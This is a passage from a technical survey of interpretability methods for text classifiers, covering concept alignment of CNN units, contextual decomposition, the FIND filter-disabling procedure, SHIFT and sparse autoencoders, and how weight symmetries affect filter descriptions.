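Na and colleagues call a unit interpretable if at least one repeated concept activates it more than any training sentence does. More than 90% of units in every layer pass this test. But this also means that the method usually measures units outside their normal range. The phrase "crt holding cm" likewise pushed a filter in the electronics network outside its normal range.

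The test is also easy to pass, because activations are averaged over the whole text. Suppose a unit adds 4 points for *law* and 1 for *tax*. In a sentence of 100 characters, one mention of *law* gives an average of 0.04. Repeating *tax* 25 times takes the same number of characters and gives 0.25. A real sentence would need seven mentions of *law* to exceed that, so the unit could count as interpretable because of a word it responds to only weakly.

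Repeating a candidate can also change its function. For example, the suffix *-s* marks a plural at the end of a noun, but it can't do this in a string of repeated *s*'s, which contains no nouns.

Na and colleagues assign every unit three concepts, even if none fits. They show one unit whose top sentences have no visible pattern and suggest that it may not respond to any concept. Another unit's top sentences contain many commas, a pattern they say their candidate concepts can't easily represent.

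Properties such as tone have no candidate concept either. One unit in the deepest block of a classifier has concepts such as "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place". Each appears only once in the unit's top sentences, which all have a similar tone. The phrases are useful clues, but a person has to read the sentences to see what they have in common. It would be safer to treat all three concepts as suggestions and keep only those that also raise the unit's activation in new, ordinary sentences.

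### Measuring selectivity

To test the alignments, Na and colleagues define a unit's selectivity as

$$\mathrm{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_{s} a_u(s) - \min_{s} a_u(s)}$$

where $\mu_-$ is the unit's mean activation on training sentences that contain none of its three concepts. They calculate $\mu_+$ for four kinds of text: the repeated concepts, a single instance of each concept, training sentences that include at least one concept, and random training sentences. The denominator is the range of the unit's activations on the training set.

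On every dataset, repeated concepts had the highest mean selectivity by a clear margin. Single instances and sentences containing a concept came next, and random sentences were lowest, near zero. Using one, five or ten concepts per unit instead of three made little difference.

The high score for repeated text is almost guaranteed, since the method selected concepts that activate the unit when repeated. The low score for random sentences is also expected, since most of them contain none of the concepts and so resemble the sentences used for $\mu_-$.

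The result for ordinary sentences that contain a concept is more informative, but those sentences come from the same training set as the candidates. If a unit's concepts are all rare phrases, many of the sentences that contain them may be among the ten that the method selected for high activation. This is the same bias that led Na and colleagues to reject average activation for choosing concepts. Measuring selectivity on held-out sentences would avoid it. Running the procedure on an untrained network would show how much selectivity the selection process creates by itself.

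A unit can also score high on a difference between averages while producing many false alarms. Na and colleagues based their measure on the class-selectivity index for image networks. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that index misleadingly high in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. One unit in the image classifier AlexNet scored 0.92 for monarch butterflies, but more than 99% of the images above the threshold that best separated butterflies from other images showed something else. A stricter threshold removed nearly all of these false alarms but caught only 59 of the 1,241 butterflies.

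Na and colleagues divide by a different quantity, so a score of 0.92 would mean something different on their scale. But a text unit could have the same problem if its concepts are rare. The share of high-activation sentences that contain a concept would usefully supplement the selectivity score.

### From morphemes to phrases

Units in early layers align more often with morphemes and words, and units in deeper layers with phrases. Na and colleagues attribute this to the length of text that each unit covers. A unit that covers only a few characters can't detect a long phrase, so the network's design makes some of this shift inevitable.

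In the translation networks, the mix of concepts changes a lot between the first layer and the fifth, then stays about the same. Na and colleagues retrained ByteNet with different numbers of encoder layers and found that translation quality changed little beyond six layers but dropped sharply with fewer than four. The two results are consistent, and suggest that this kind of analysis could help in choosing a network's depth. They don't show that the later layers of the original 15-layer network are useless.

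Concepts that belong to the same unit also become more similar in meaning in deeper layers, as measured by the distance between their embeddings. Some of this increase could come from phrases that share words. A phrase's embedding is the average of its words' embeddings, so "worst" and "absolute worst place" are automatically close. Repeating the measurement without concepts that share a word would give a clearer measure of similarity in meaning.

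Deeper layers also contain more distinct concepts. In the classifiers, this is partly because deeper layers have more units. The first block can contain at most 192 concepts, and the last at most 1,536.

### Why some concepts have many units

Some concepts align with many units and others with none. In the last layer of the AG News classifier, the number of units per concept has a correlation of 0.73 with the concept's frequency in the training texts. It has a correlation of 0.49 with the concept's effect on the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Na and colleagues measure this effect by replacing the concept with meaningless characters, written $\mathrm{Occ}_c(s)$:

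$$\mathrm{DEL}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Occ}_c(s), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(s, y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(s,y)$ is the loss for sentence $s$ with correct label $y$. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but the order above matches its statement that a large positive value marks an important concept.

Na and colleagues conclude that the network learns to identify frequent and important concepts. That is plausible, but the method would find frequent concepts more often anyway, because it takes a unit's candidate concepts only from its top ten sentences. A concept that occurs in 5% of sentences has a 40% chance of appearing among ten random ones, while a concept that occurs in 0.1% has a 1% chance. Dividing the number of units aligned with a concept by the number of units for which it was a candidate could correct for this.

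The two correlations also overlap, because replacing a concept changes only the sentences that contain it. Its effect on the average loss therefore equals its frequency times the average change in loss on those sentences. Measuring importance as the change per affected sentence would separate it from frequency.

### Searching for an artificial input

For networks that read words, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*, construct an artificial input instead. They studied networks with three layers for film reviews and four for AG News. For one sentence, they choose the three positions in a hidden layer that contribute most to the predicted class, using gradients. They then search for an input $X$ that produces a similar pattern of activations at each position:

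$$\max_X\; \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}'(X) - \lambda_1 \lVert X\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sim}(X)$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}$ holds the activations from the real sentence, and $\mathbf{a}'(X)$ holds those from the artificial input. The second term keeps the input small, and the third makes its word vectors similar to one another. Yuan and colleagues average those vectors and list the real words nearest to the average.

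This could be useful in deep layers, but their experiments concentrate on the first one, where the search has a simple answer. If we leave out the similarity term and assume that the relevant filters stay active, the best input is

$$X^* = \frac{1}{2\lambda_1}\sum_k a_k \mathbf{f}_k$$

This is a weighted sum of the filters' own weights. Finding the nearest words to it has the same problem as finding the nearest word to a single slot. The averaging also discards word order, so the result can suggest a topic or a tone but can't show that a unit responds to *not* followed by *good*.

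### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition measures how much any chosen group of words or characters contributes to one prediction. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) developed it for LSTMs in *Beyond Word Importance*. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", the method scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, while the older methods they tested scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

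*Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (Godin, Demuynck and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to convolutional networks. The method splits every value in the network into a part $\beta$ from the chosen characters and a part $\gamma$ from everything else. In a convolution, $\beta$ is the sum of the chosen characters' slot scores, and $\gamma$ is the sum of the others. The bias stays separate until ReLU and then becomes part of $\gamma$.

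ReLU doesn't split neatly, because its output depends on both parts together. The method divides it much like a Shapley value, by averaging over every order of adding the parts. When the bias is zero, the chosen characters receive

$$L(\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma)\big]$$

Both parts from the pooled position then go to the final layer, whose weights turn them into contributions to each class.

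Suppose the chosen characters have a slot score of 3 and the rest have -1. Contextual decomposition instead assigns them 2.5 and -0.5. Both pairs add up to the filter's output of 2, and the two methods agree whenever no part is negative. The total is exact, but once ReLU is involved, how it is divided between the two groups is a matter of convention. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) also notes that in an LSTM, contextual decomposition only approximates a word's effect on the prediction.

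Godin and colleagues tested a CNN with one convolutional layer, max-pooling and a linear final layer, so the exact credits from slot scores would have worked for it too. But contextual decomposition let them compare the CNN with an LSTM using the same method.

It is less clear whether this method works in deep text CNNs. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, report that a similar algorithm performed poorly on deeper image networks. They changed it by dividing the bias between the two parts and by giving the chosen group $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$ instead of an average. If two groups have scores of 3 and -1, the first gets 3 when chosen and the second gets 0, so contributions measured separately no longer add up to 2, the ReLU of the combined score.

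### Do character patterns match grammar?

Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, expected the filters of a character-level language model to detect morphemes. The strings that most activated the filters were generally not valid morphemes, although the filters' combined output did distinguish prefixes and suffixes from other strings. A possible reason, given in *Charagram* (2016), is that each character filter is under pressure to capture several similar patterns.

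Godin and colleagues studied whole predictions instead of single filters. Their networks receive one word without its context and predict grammatical features such as gender, number and tense. The CNN has 525 filters covering one to six characters, and the LSTM reads each word in both directions. Average accuracy, in percent, was similar for the two networks:

| Language | Most common label | CNN | LSTM |
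|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 82.2 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Swedish | 69.8 | 90.1 | 89.5 |

They first checked the explanations by adding a new character to Spanish words so that it predicted singular or plural with a known reliability. When the character was perfectly reliable, the CNN classified all the singular test words correctly, and contextual decomposition always gave the character the largest contribution. As it became less reliable, the credit moved to the real word endings. This is good evidence that the method can find a single decisive character, but it doesn't test how well the method divides credit among several.

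The main test used words that linguists had segmented by hand. In *económicas*, for example, *a* marks the feminine and *s* the plural. The test covered 278 pairs of a word and a feature for Finnish, 340 for Spanish and 137 for Swedish. For each pair, Godin and colleagues ranked all groups of characters of the same length as the correct segment.

Among combinations of neighbouring characters, the correct segment ranked in the top two in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and network. Among all combinations of characters, the figure was still above 67% for Spanish and Swedish and above 50% for Finnish.

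In a ten-letter word, random guessing would put a single correct character in the top two only 20% of the time. But many of these segments are suffixes, so a rule that always chose the end of the word might also do well. Godin and colleagues don't report that baseline. Their ranking also uses the correct segment's length, which makes the task easier than finding the segment from scratch.

The patterns themselves are more convincing. The table shows some of the groups that most often made the largest contribution in words the CNN classified correctly.

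| Feature | One character | Two characters | Three characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish past tense | *i* (71%), *t* (8%) | *ui* (12%), *si* (11%) | *tii* (3%) |
| Spanish feminine | *a* (77%), *ó* (14%) | final *a* (34%), *as* (20%), *ió* (7%) | *dad* (5%), *sió* (2%) |
| Swedish plural | *n* (21%), *a* (18%), *r* (15%) | *rn* (8%), *na* (5%), *or* (4%) | *rna* (7%), *arn* (3%) |

"Final *a*" counts as two characters because the network also reads a marker for the end of the word. Finnish marks the past tense with *i*, which sometimes appears as *si*. Spanish nouns ending in *-d* or *-ión*, such as *ciudad* and *precisión*, are typically feminine even though they lack a final *a*.

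The Swedish results show why a mismatch with the linguists' segments isn't always an error. The ending *-na* follows a plural suffix such as *-or*, so it is a reliable sign of the plural even though linguists assign the plural to the earlier suffix. Training a network only to predict the label doesn't favor one clue over the other.

Godin and colleagues also looked at Spanish words that end in *a* but aren't feminine, such as the verb *gusta* ("likes"). The CNN correctly classified 199 of 243 such words as not feminine. In *gusta*, the final *a* counted towards feminine and the stem *gust* counted against it.

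They suggest that the network generally gets these words right by finding enough evidence against the feminine. The strongest positive contributions didn't differ between the words it got right and those it got wrong. The strongest negative contributions differed somewhat, but the p-value was 0.07, above their threshold of 0.05. The explanation for *gusta* is clear, but the evidence that it applies to other words is weak.

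## Improving a classifier by switching filters off

If a filter responds to something it shouldn't, the simplest repair is to stop the classifier from using that filter. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni designed *FIND* (Feature Investigation aNd Disabling) to let people do this without any knowledge of machine learning. Their experiments also help us understand filters, because removing one shows whether the network depends on it.

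### The FIND procedure

The procedure first makes a word cloud for each filter, showing the n-grams that the filter pooled from the training texts, with higher-scoring n-grams in larger type. People choose the class that the cloud suggests, or answer that it could be either. If the majority doesn't choose the class that the filter supports in the final layer, the procedure switches the filter off. This removes filters whose final-layer weights support the wrong class and filters whose phrases have nothing to do with the task.

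Switching off a filter requires only a small change to the last line of the network:

$$\mathbf{o} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

The mask $\mathbf{Q}$ has the same shape as the weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Every entry of $\mathbf{Q}$ starts at 1. Setting column $j$ to zero removes filter $j$ from all the class scores. Training then resumes on the original data, but only $\mathbf{W}$ and the biases $\mathbf{b}$ can change.

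Retraining matters even if the filter was useless. The filter in the ten-text example had an average pooled value of 2.53. If its weights for the two classes differ by 1, removing it moves the average text 2.53 points towards the class with the lower weight. Retraining can adjust the biases to compensate.

All the main experiments used CNNs with 30 filters, ten for each of the lengths two, three and four. For each task, the researchers trained three networks from different random starting points and averaged the results. Ten crowdworkers answered each question, so each task required 900 answers.

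### Whether people recognise useful filters

For the first experiment, the researchers used small training sets so that some filters would be good and others poor. One task was to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative after training on 500 examples. The other was to sort Amazon reviews into four product categories after training on 100.

The Yelp workers rated each cloud on a five-point scale. A filter scored 2 if its cloud mostly conveyed the class it supports and -2 if it mostly conveyed the opposite class. Some workers read one low-rated filter's cloud as positive, although the filter's weights were 0.209 for positive and 0.385 for negative.

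The researchers then divided each network's filters into three groups of ten by average score and removed one or two groups at a time. The table shows macro F1, which gives every class equal weight.

| Filters removed | Yelp | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| lowest-rated ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| highest-rated ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| middle and lowest | 0.705 | 0.754 |
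| highest and lowest | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| highest and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |

On both tasks, removing the ten highest-rated filters hurt performance the most, and removing the ten lowest-rated hurt it the least. The slight improvement on Yelp from removing the lowest-rated filters is weaker evidence, because scores varied by about 0.04 between the three networks.

It would be useful to compare this with a ranking made without people, for example by multiplying each filter's average pooled value by the difference between its class weights. If that ranking predicted how much removing each filter hurts the classifier as well as the workers' judgements did, the judgements would add little in this experiment, although they could still identify filters that will fail on other kinds of text.

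The procedure worked much less well on a recurrent network. On Yelp, removing the network's ten highest-rated units barely changed macro F1 (0.799 to 0.798), while removing the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. The researchers suspect that the clouds described these units badly. A cloud can show all of a CNN filter's pooled n-grams, but a recurrent unit's value can depend on words throughout the text.

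### Removal as causal evidence

Removing a filter is an intervention, so it can show that the filter affects the decision, which measuring purity cannot. But *FIND* retrains the final layer after removing filters, so its results measure only the loss that the remaining filters can't make up for.

The Amazon results show that a small loss can be misleading. Removing the ten lowest-rated filters from the full network caused a loss of 0.8 points, but removing them after the ten highest-rated filters were already gone caused a loss of 7.5 points. The low-rated filters apparently contain useful information that the network can usually get from other filters.

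Measuring a filter's contribution to the current network requires keeping the final layer fixed. Replacing the filter's value with its average, instead of zero, would avoid shifting all the class scores. Running the test both with and without retraining would distinguish filters that the network ignores from filters that it uses but can replace.

Removing a filter doesn't identify which phrases made it useful. The word cloud of a filter whose removal hurts accuracy may be full of praise, but some of the lost accuracy could come from phrases too small to notice in the cloud. Measuring the effect of removal on different kinds of text helps, because a filter for an irrelevant clue should be useful only where that clue occurs.

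### Clues that work only in the training data

The researchers did this with a network that separates Christian from atheist posts in the 20 Newsgroups collection. Based on the workers' answers, they switched off an average of 14.33 filters. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion.

Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as *Keith*, *Gregg* and *Schneider*. These names help to classify posts from the same newsgroups but not web pages by other people. The opposite changes in the two scores fit this explanation well, because both scores should have fallen if the disabled filters had detected generally useful phrases. Switching off 14 random filters would be a worthwhile control, since having fewer filters may itself reduce overfitting.

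A second network, trained on 3,000 reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery, had fewer obvious faults. The workers' answers led to an average of six filters being disabled, including one that responded to "my ... year old". The phrase often appears in favourable reviews, such as "my 3 year old son loves this", but a child's age isn't a reason to like a product. Disabling these filters lowered macro F1 on clothing reviews from 0.862 to 0.856 and raised it on music reviews from 0.695 to 0.701. The changes are small, probably because most of the filters were already relevant.

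Whether the "year old" filter is a fault depends on where the classifier will be used. For a shop that only sells clothes, the phrase is useful evidence and there is little reason to switch the filter off. The people judging the clouds therefore need to know what kinds of text the classifier will receive.

### Gender bias

Another experiment used biographies of surgeons and nurses. Most of the nurses in such data are women and most of the surgeons are men, so classifiers often mistake female surgeons for nurses and male nurses for surgeons. The researchers measured the bias with the false-positive gap

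$$\mathrm{FPED} = \sum_{t} |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t|$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate, here the share of surgeons classified as nurses, and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ is the same rate among texts that mention men or women. The false-negative gap, FNED, does the same for nurses classified as surgeons. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of all nurses, but 3% of those whose biographies mention women and 35% of those whose biographies mention men. The false-negative gap is then 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32.

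They also tested a classifier for abusive language, trained on a dataset in which texts about women are disproportionately labelled as abusive.

| Task and rule | Filters disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, crowd | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, stricter | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
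| Abuse, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abuse, crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abuse, stricter | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

On the biographies, the crowd's choices greatly reduced both gaps but lowered macro F1 by 1.6 points. Workers were instructed not to treat gendered words as evidence for an occupation. But some clouds contained phrases like "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", which workers reasonably assigned to an occupation, so those filters stayed on. Under the stricter rule, one annotator disabled every filter with gendered words in its prominent phrases, and the gaps shrank further.

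A gap can also shrink because the classifier starts making more mistakes about the group it used to favour. The results don't include separate error rates for men and women, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from fewer mistakes about female surgeons and male nurses.

On abusive language, the crowd workers' choices made the bias worse. They had kept filters for phrases that were both abusive and gendered, such as "these girls are terrible". With 12 other filters switched off, retraining on the same biased data may have given these filters more influence.

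The stricter rule reduced both gaps, but only by about as much as they varied between the three networks. It also lowered F1 for the abusive class from 0.682 to 0.614. On a second dataset, of Wikipedia comments, it reduced the false-negative gap but left the false-positive gap almost unchanged. Those gaps were measured on a classifier that hardly worked on that dataset, since the original network's F1 for abusive comments was only 0.179.

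### Filters that can't be half disabled

These cases show the procedure's main weakness, which is that the mask switches a whole filter on or off, even though one filter can hold several patterns or combine a useful word with a harmful one. For example, removing the filter for "his surgical expertise" loses evidence about surgery, but keeping it lets *his* influence the decision.

Slot scores also make it possible to edit part of a filter instead of switching the whole filter off, though *FIND* doesn't include this. Suppose a filter gives "his surgical expertise" the slot scores 1.5, 3 and 0.5, and "her surgical expertise" the scores -1, 3 and 0.5. The totals are 5 and 2.5, so the man's biography scores twice as high for the same experience. Giving *his* and *her* an equal score in the first slot would remove the difference and keep the contribution from *surgical*.

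For filters with unrelated patterns, one might instead disable part of the filter's range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tried this on individual neurons in language models. For each concept, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's activation, and then intervened only on values in the range

$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\; \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

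where $\tau$ sets the width. This caused up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than masking whole neurons.

The method works only if the patterns produce different activations, which they may not do in a text CNN. In the Yelp filter that responds to both praise and "go wrong", the two clusters have similar average totals, so a range that covered one would probably cover much of the other. Their slot scores differ far more, especially in the third slot. If one of the patterns were harmful, excluding its n-grams by their slot scores before pooling would make more sense. The filter would then return its best remaining n-gram.

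### The labour of reading larger models

Collecting ten answers for each of 30 filters is modest work, but the quality classifier in *Minerva* has 1,152 filters and would need 11,520 answers. The transformer BERT has 768 units before its final layer, and the researchers suggest disabling its attention heads instead, which are larger and fewer. They also warn that word clouds can reveal sensitive training texts to the people judging the clouds.

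Recent work on language models often uses sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from a much larger set. The features are usually easier to interpret than the original units, which helps with mixed patterns, but there are many more of them.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, obtained 6,144 features from a BERT news classifier. Their tool, SAEfarer, helps people choose which ones to read. It can rank features by how often the model makes a particular mistake on the texts that activate them, such as labeling a technology story as business news. The same ranking would work for CNN filters, using the texts that push each filter's activation to its threshold or above.

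Five PhD students who tested the tool found the rankings helpful. But they sometimes couldn't tell from the short extracts whether the model had made a mistake or the text was mislabeled, so they wanted to see whole texts. The same problem could affect word clouds, which show even less context.

### Removing features from language models

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of features a person has to inspect by considering only those with the largest estimated effect on the classifier. Their method, SHIFT, is otherwise similar to FIND. In both, a person judges which features are irrelevant, the method sets those to zero, and the classifier can then be retrained.

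Researchers built a classifier on the small language model Pythia-70M and trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The classifier was 61.9% accurate on a balanced test set. They read 67 features and removed the 55 that they considered irrelevant, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining raised it to 93.1%, about the same as training on balanced data from the start.

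Marks and colleagues gave up on applying the method to the model's ordinary neurons because almost none of them were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns such results into a score:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

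$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the removal, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. On Pythia-70M, removing features without retraining scores 0.86, and removing neurons scores 0.44.

Results were less encouraging when Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied SHIFT to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Removing features raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 72.8%, a score of 0.13. Retraining the final classifier without those features then raised it to 94.2%. Perhaps the original classifier gave little weight to evidence about professions because gender was enough to get every training example right. *FIND* reports results only after retraining, so its experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from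 removal alone.

Yin and colleagues also propose a faster way to select the features, using a linear regression that gives most features a weight of zero. On Gemma-2-2B, this cut selection time from 371 seconds to 47 and slightly raised accuracy. The times don't include reading the selected features, and the method saves little of that human work, since it only reduced their number from 65 to 55.

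### Deleting the words instead

Gender is an easy bias to remove from biographies because a few common words reveal it. According to the online post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a classifier built on Pythia-70M reached 93.7% accuracy when trained on texts with the gendered pronouns and titles deleted. This matches the accuracy of SHIFT with retraining, but the classifier used an earlier layer of the model than Marks and colleagues did. On their layer, it reached 86.5%.

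*FIND* has no such comparison for its biographies of surgeons and nurses. Its results show that disabling filters can reduce gender bias, but deleting words like *his* and *she* might have worked as well with less effort.

A commenter on the post accepted the criticism but noted that reading features can expose a misleading clue nobody had noticed, while deleting words requires knowing the clue in advance. Few people, for example, would think to delete children's ages before training a classifier on clothing reviews. The "my ... year old" filter and the names in the newsgroup posts are therefore better arguments for FIND than its results on gender.

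Language models can now do some of this searching. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to propose suspicious patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. They then use statistical tests to select the patterns associated with a particular label. For example, the word *never* is associated with contradiction in MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. This association doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the word.

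To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern, researchers have a language model edit texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, then measure how the classifier's predictions change. This confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa, a related model, on six. The procedure found no patterns that the classifier exploited on sentiment.

Ravuru and Srivastava then retrain the final layer on a sample in which each confirmed pattern is equally common in every class. FIND could use this step too. When FIND retrains on the original data, relying on any remaining filter that detects a misleading clue still helps the classifier fit that data, which may be why the abusive-language classifier became more biased. A balanced sample would remove much of that benefit, including for filters that people keep because they also detect something useful.

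## Testing whether a description of a filter is correct

People chose which filters to switch off after looking at each filter's most prominent phrases. A description written that way, such as "responds to confident praise", is a claim about every phrase the filter might receive, so it needs testing on phrases that weren't used to write it. It also has to describe the network's behaviour. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same classifier, and a description that fits only one set is about those particular weights.

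### Why single filters are a reasonable unit

If a network had no pooling and no ReLU, reading its filters one by one would make little sense. We could replace any two filters with their sum and their difference, adjust the final layer to compensate, and get the same predictions, even though the new filters would respond most strongly to different phrases.

Max-pooling prevents this. The hand-worked network with two filters classifies "very good" as positive and "not very good" as negative. The table shows its pooled values and what they would be if the two filters were replaced by their sum and difference.

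| Text | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Sum | Filter 1 minus filter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| not very good | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Both new filters pool "very good" from both texts, so *not* doesn't affect the pooled values and no final layer could distinguish the texts.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes to a layer the rest of a network can undo. An invertible matrix $A$ qualifies if some other invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

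$$\sigma(A\mathbf{x}) = B\,\sigma(\mathbf{x})$$

for every input $\mathbf{x}$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. For ReLU, $A$ can only reorder the units and multiply each one by its own positive number. Max-pooling permits both of these changes too.

They also tested whether this affects how readable units are. They measured the share of units in an image network that match a concept from a fixed list. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share fell as they rotated the units into mixtures of one another. It didn't fall in a version with no ReLU at that point in the network, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no ReLU there. The networks without ReLU started with far fewer matching units, so the share had less room to fall, but the result fits the theory well.

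This is a good reason to start with single filters, but a filter can still respond to more than one pattern, as the Yelp filter does with praise and "go wrong".

### Numbers that depend on how the network stores its weights

The freedom to rescale matters for anyone comparing filters. For any positive number $c$, the change

$$\mathbf{f}_j \to c\,\mathbf{f}_j, \qquad \beta_j \to c\,\beta_j, \qquad W_{kj} \to W_{kj}/c$$

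leaves every prediction the same. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same freedom for fully connected ReLU networks. With $c=10$, "still working perfect" would score 64.2 instead of 6.42. In the complaint about the product that wasn't loud, "did n't work" scored 4.83 on one filter and "a bad product" scored 3.95 on another, but those numbers alone don't show which phrase mattered more.

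Rescaling a filter doesn't change purity, coverage, the ranking of n-grams, or the product of weight and pooled value. But a threshold in points depends on the filter's scale, so it makes no sense to use the same one for every filter. The same is true of the clustering bandwidth, unless each filter's bandwidth is computed from the distances between its own n-grams.

Godfrey and colleagues note that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduces this freedom. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights, it adds

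$$c^2\lVert\mathbf{f}_j\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{c^2}\lVert\mathbf{W}_{:j}\rVert^2$$

for each filter, ignoring the bias, where $\mathbf{W}_{:j}$ holds the filter's weights in the final layer. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal. Training then tends to make a filter about as long a vector as its output weights, but those lengths can still differ from one filter to the next, so raw scores remain hard to compare.

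If the filters have biases, we could add the same vector to every word embedding and adjust each filter's bias so that its output stays the same. Every score in a slot would then change by the same amount, so the differences between words would stay the same. This is another reason to measure slot scores from the slot's average.

### Why "nearest words" depend on the measure

A more general change mixes the numbers inside the embeddings. If $A$ is any invertible matrix, we can replace every embedding $\mathbf{w}$ with $A\mathbf{w}$ and undo the change in the filters:

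$$\langle A\mathbf{w},\, (A^{-1})^{\top}\mathbf{f}^{(s)} \rangle = \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{f}^{(s)} \rangle$$

Multiplying the second number in every embedding by 4 and dividing the second weight in every slot by 4 leaves all slot scores the same, but it usually changes cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. For example, the first slot of the hand-worked filter changes from (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0.25).

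| Word | Slot score, before and after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| very | 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| good | 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

By cosine similarity, the word nearest to the slot changes from *very* to *good*, and the classifier hasn't changed at all.

Ready-made embeddings already contain this kind of arbitrariness. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that several common methods, including GloVe, determine the vectors only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix. GloVe produced the starting vectors for Jacovi and colleagues' networks. Cosine similarity stays the same only if the matrix rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space. For 50-dimensional embeddings, Carrington and colleagues' formula gives 1,274 independent ways to change the similarities without worsening the training objective.

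*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) likewise shows that cosine similarities can be arbitrary even when the inner products are unique. A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), argues that this happens because the measure doesn't match the training, and that forcing all vectors to the same length during training removes the mismatch. A standard TextCNN doesn't constrain the lengths of its vectors in this way.

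Lists of nearest words can still be useful hints, because training starts from particular vectors rather than picking an equivalent set at random. The change in the nearest neighbour of *bad* from *good* to *terrible*, for example, was clearly meaningful. But a slot score is better evidence of what a filter responds to. Cosine similarity between weights calls for the same caution when looking for duplicate filters. The correlation between two filters' pooled values over the same texts is a better test because it doesn't depend on how the network stores its embeddings.

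### Five checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The last column lists the closest equivalent to each check in the text-CNN studies described so far.

| Check | Error it catches | Closest test on a text CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Read phrases from the whole range of scores | The description fits only the strongest responses | Jacovi and colleagues clustered all n-grams above the threshold |
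| Repeat with a second corpus | The pattern comes from the corpus | *FIND* tested whole classifiers on other kinds of text |
| Predict the scores of unseen n-grams | The description is too vague or too broad | None |
| Remove the filter, then a random one | The filter hardly affects decisions | *FIND* removed groups of filters by rating, but no random groups |
| Retrain and match the filters | The filter is an accident of one training run | *FIND* averaged three runs without matching their filters |

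### Reading the whole range

Guo and Farrell (2025), in *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery*, wanted each filter in an image classifier to detect one part of an object, such as a bird's beak. They ranked the images by a filter's maximum response and displayed examples from the whole ranking, whereas most visualisations show only the top images. Many filters responded to several patterns. Images with stronger responses were more likely to contain the filter's main pattern.

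For a text filter, one could sort the reviews by pooled value, divide them into ten equal groups, and take ten pooled n-grams from each. Someone who can't see the pooled values then marks which of the 100 phrases fit the description. If nine of the ten phrases fit in the top group but only three fit in the group just above the threshold, the description should say that it fits high values better. The test should also include the groups below the threshold, because if the description fits their phrases just as often, it probably describes the reviews in general.

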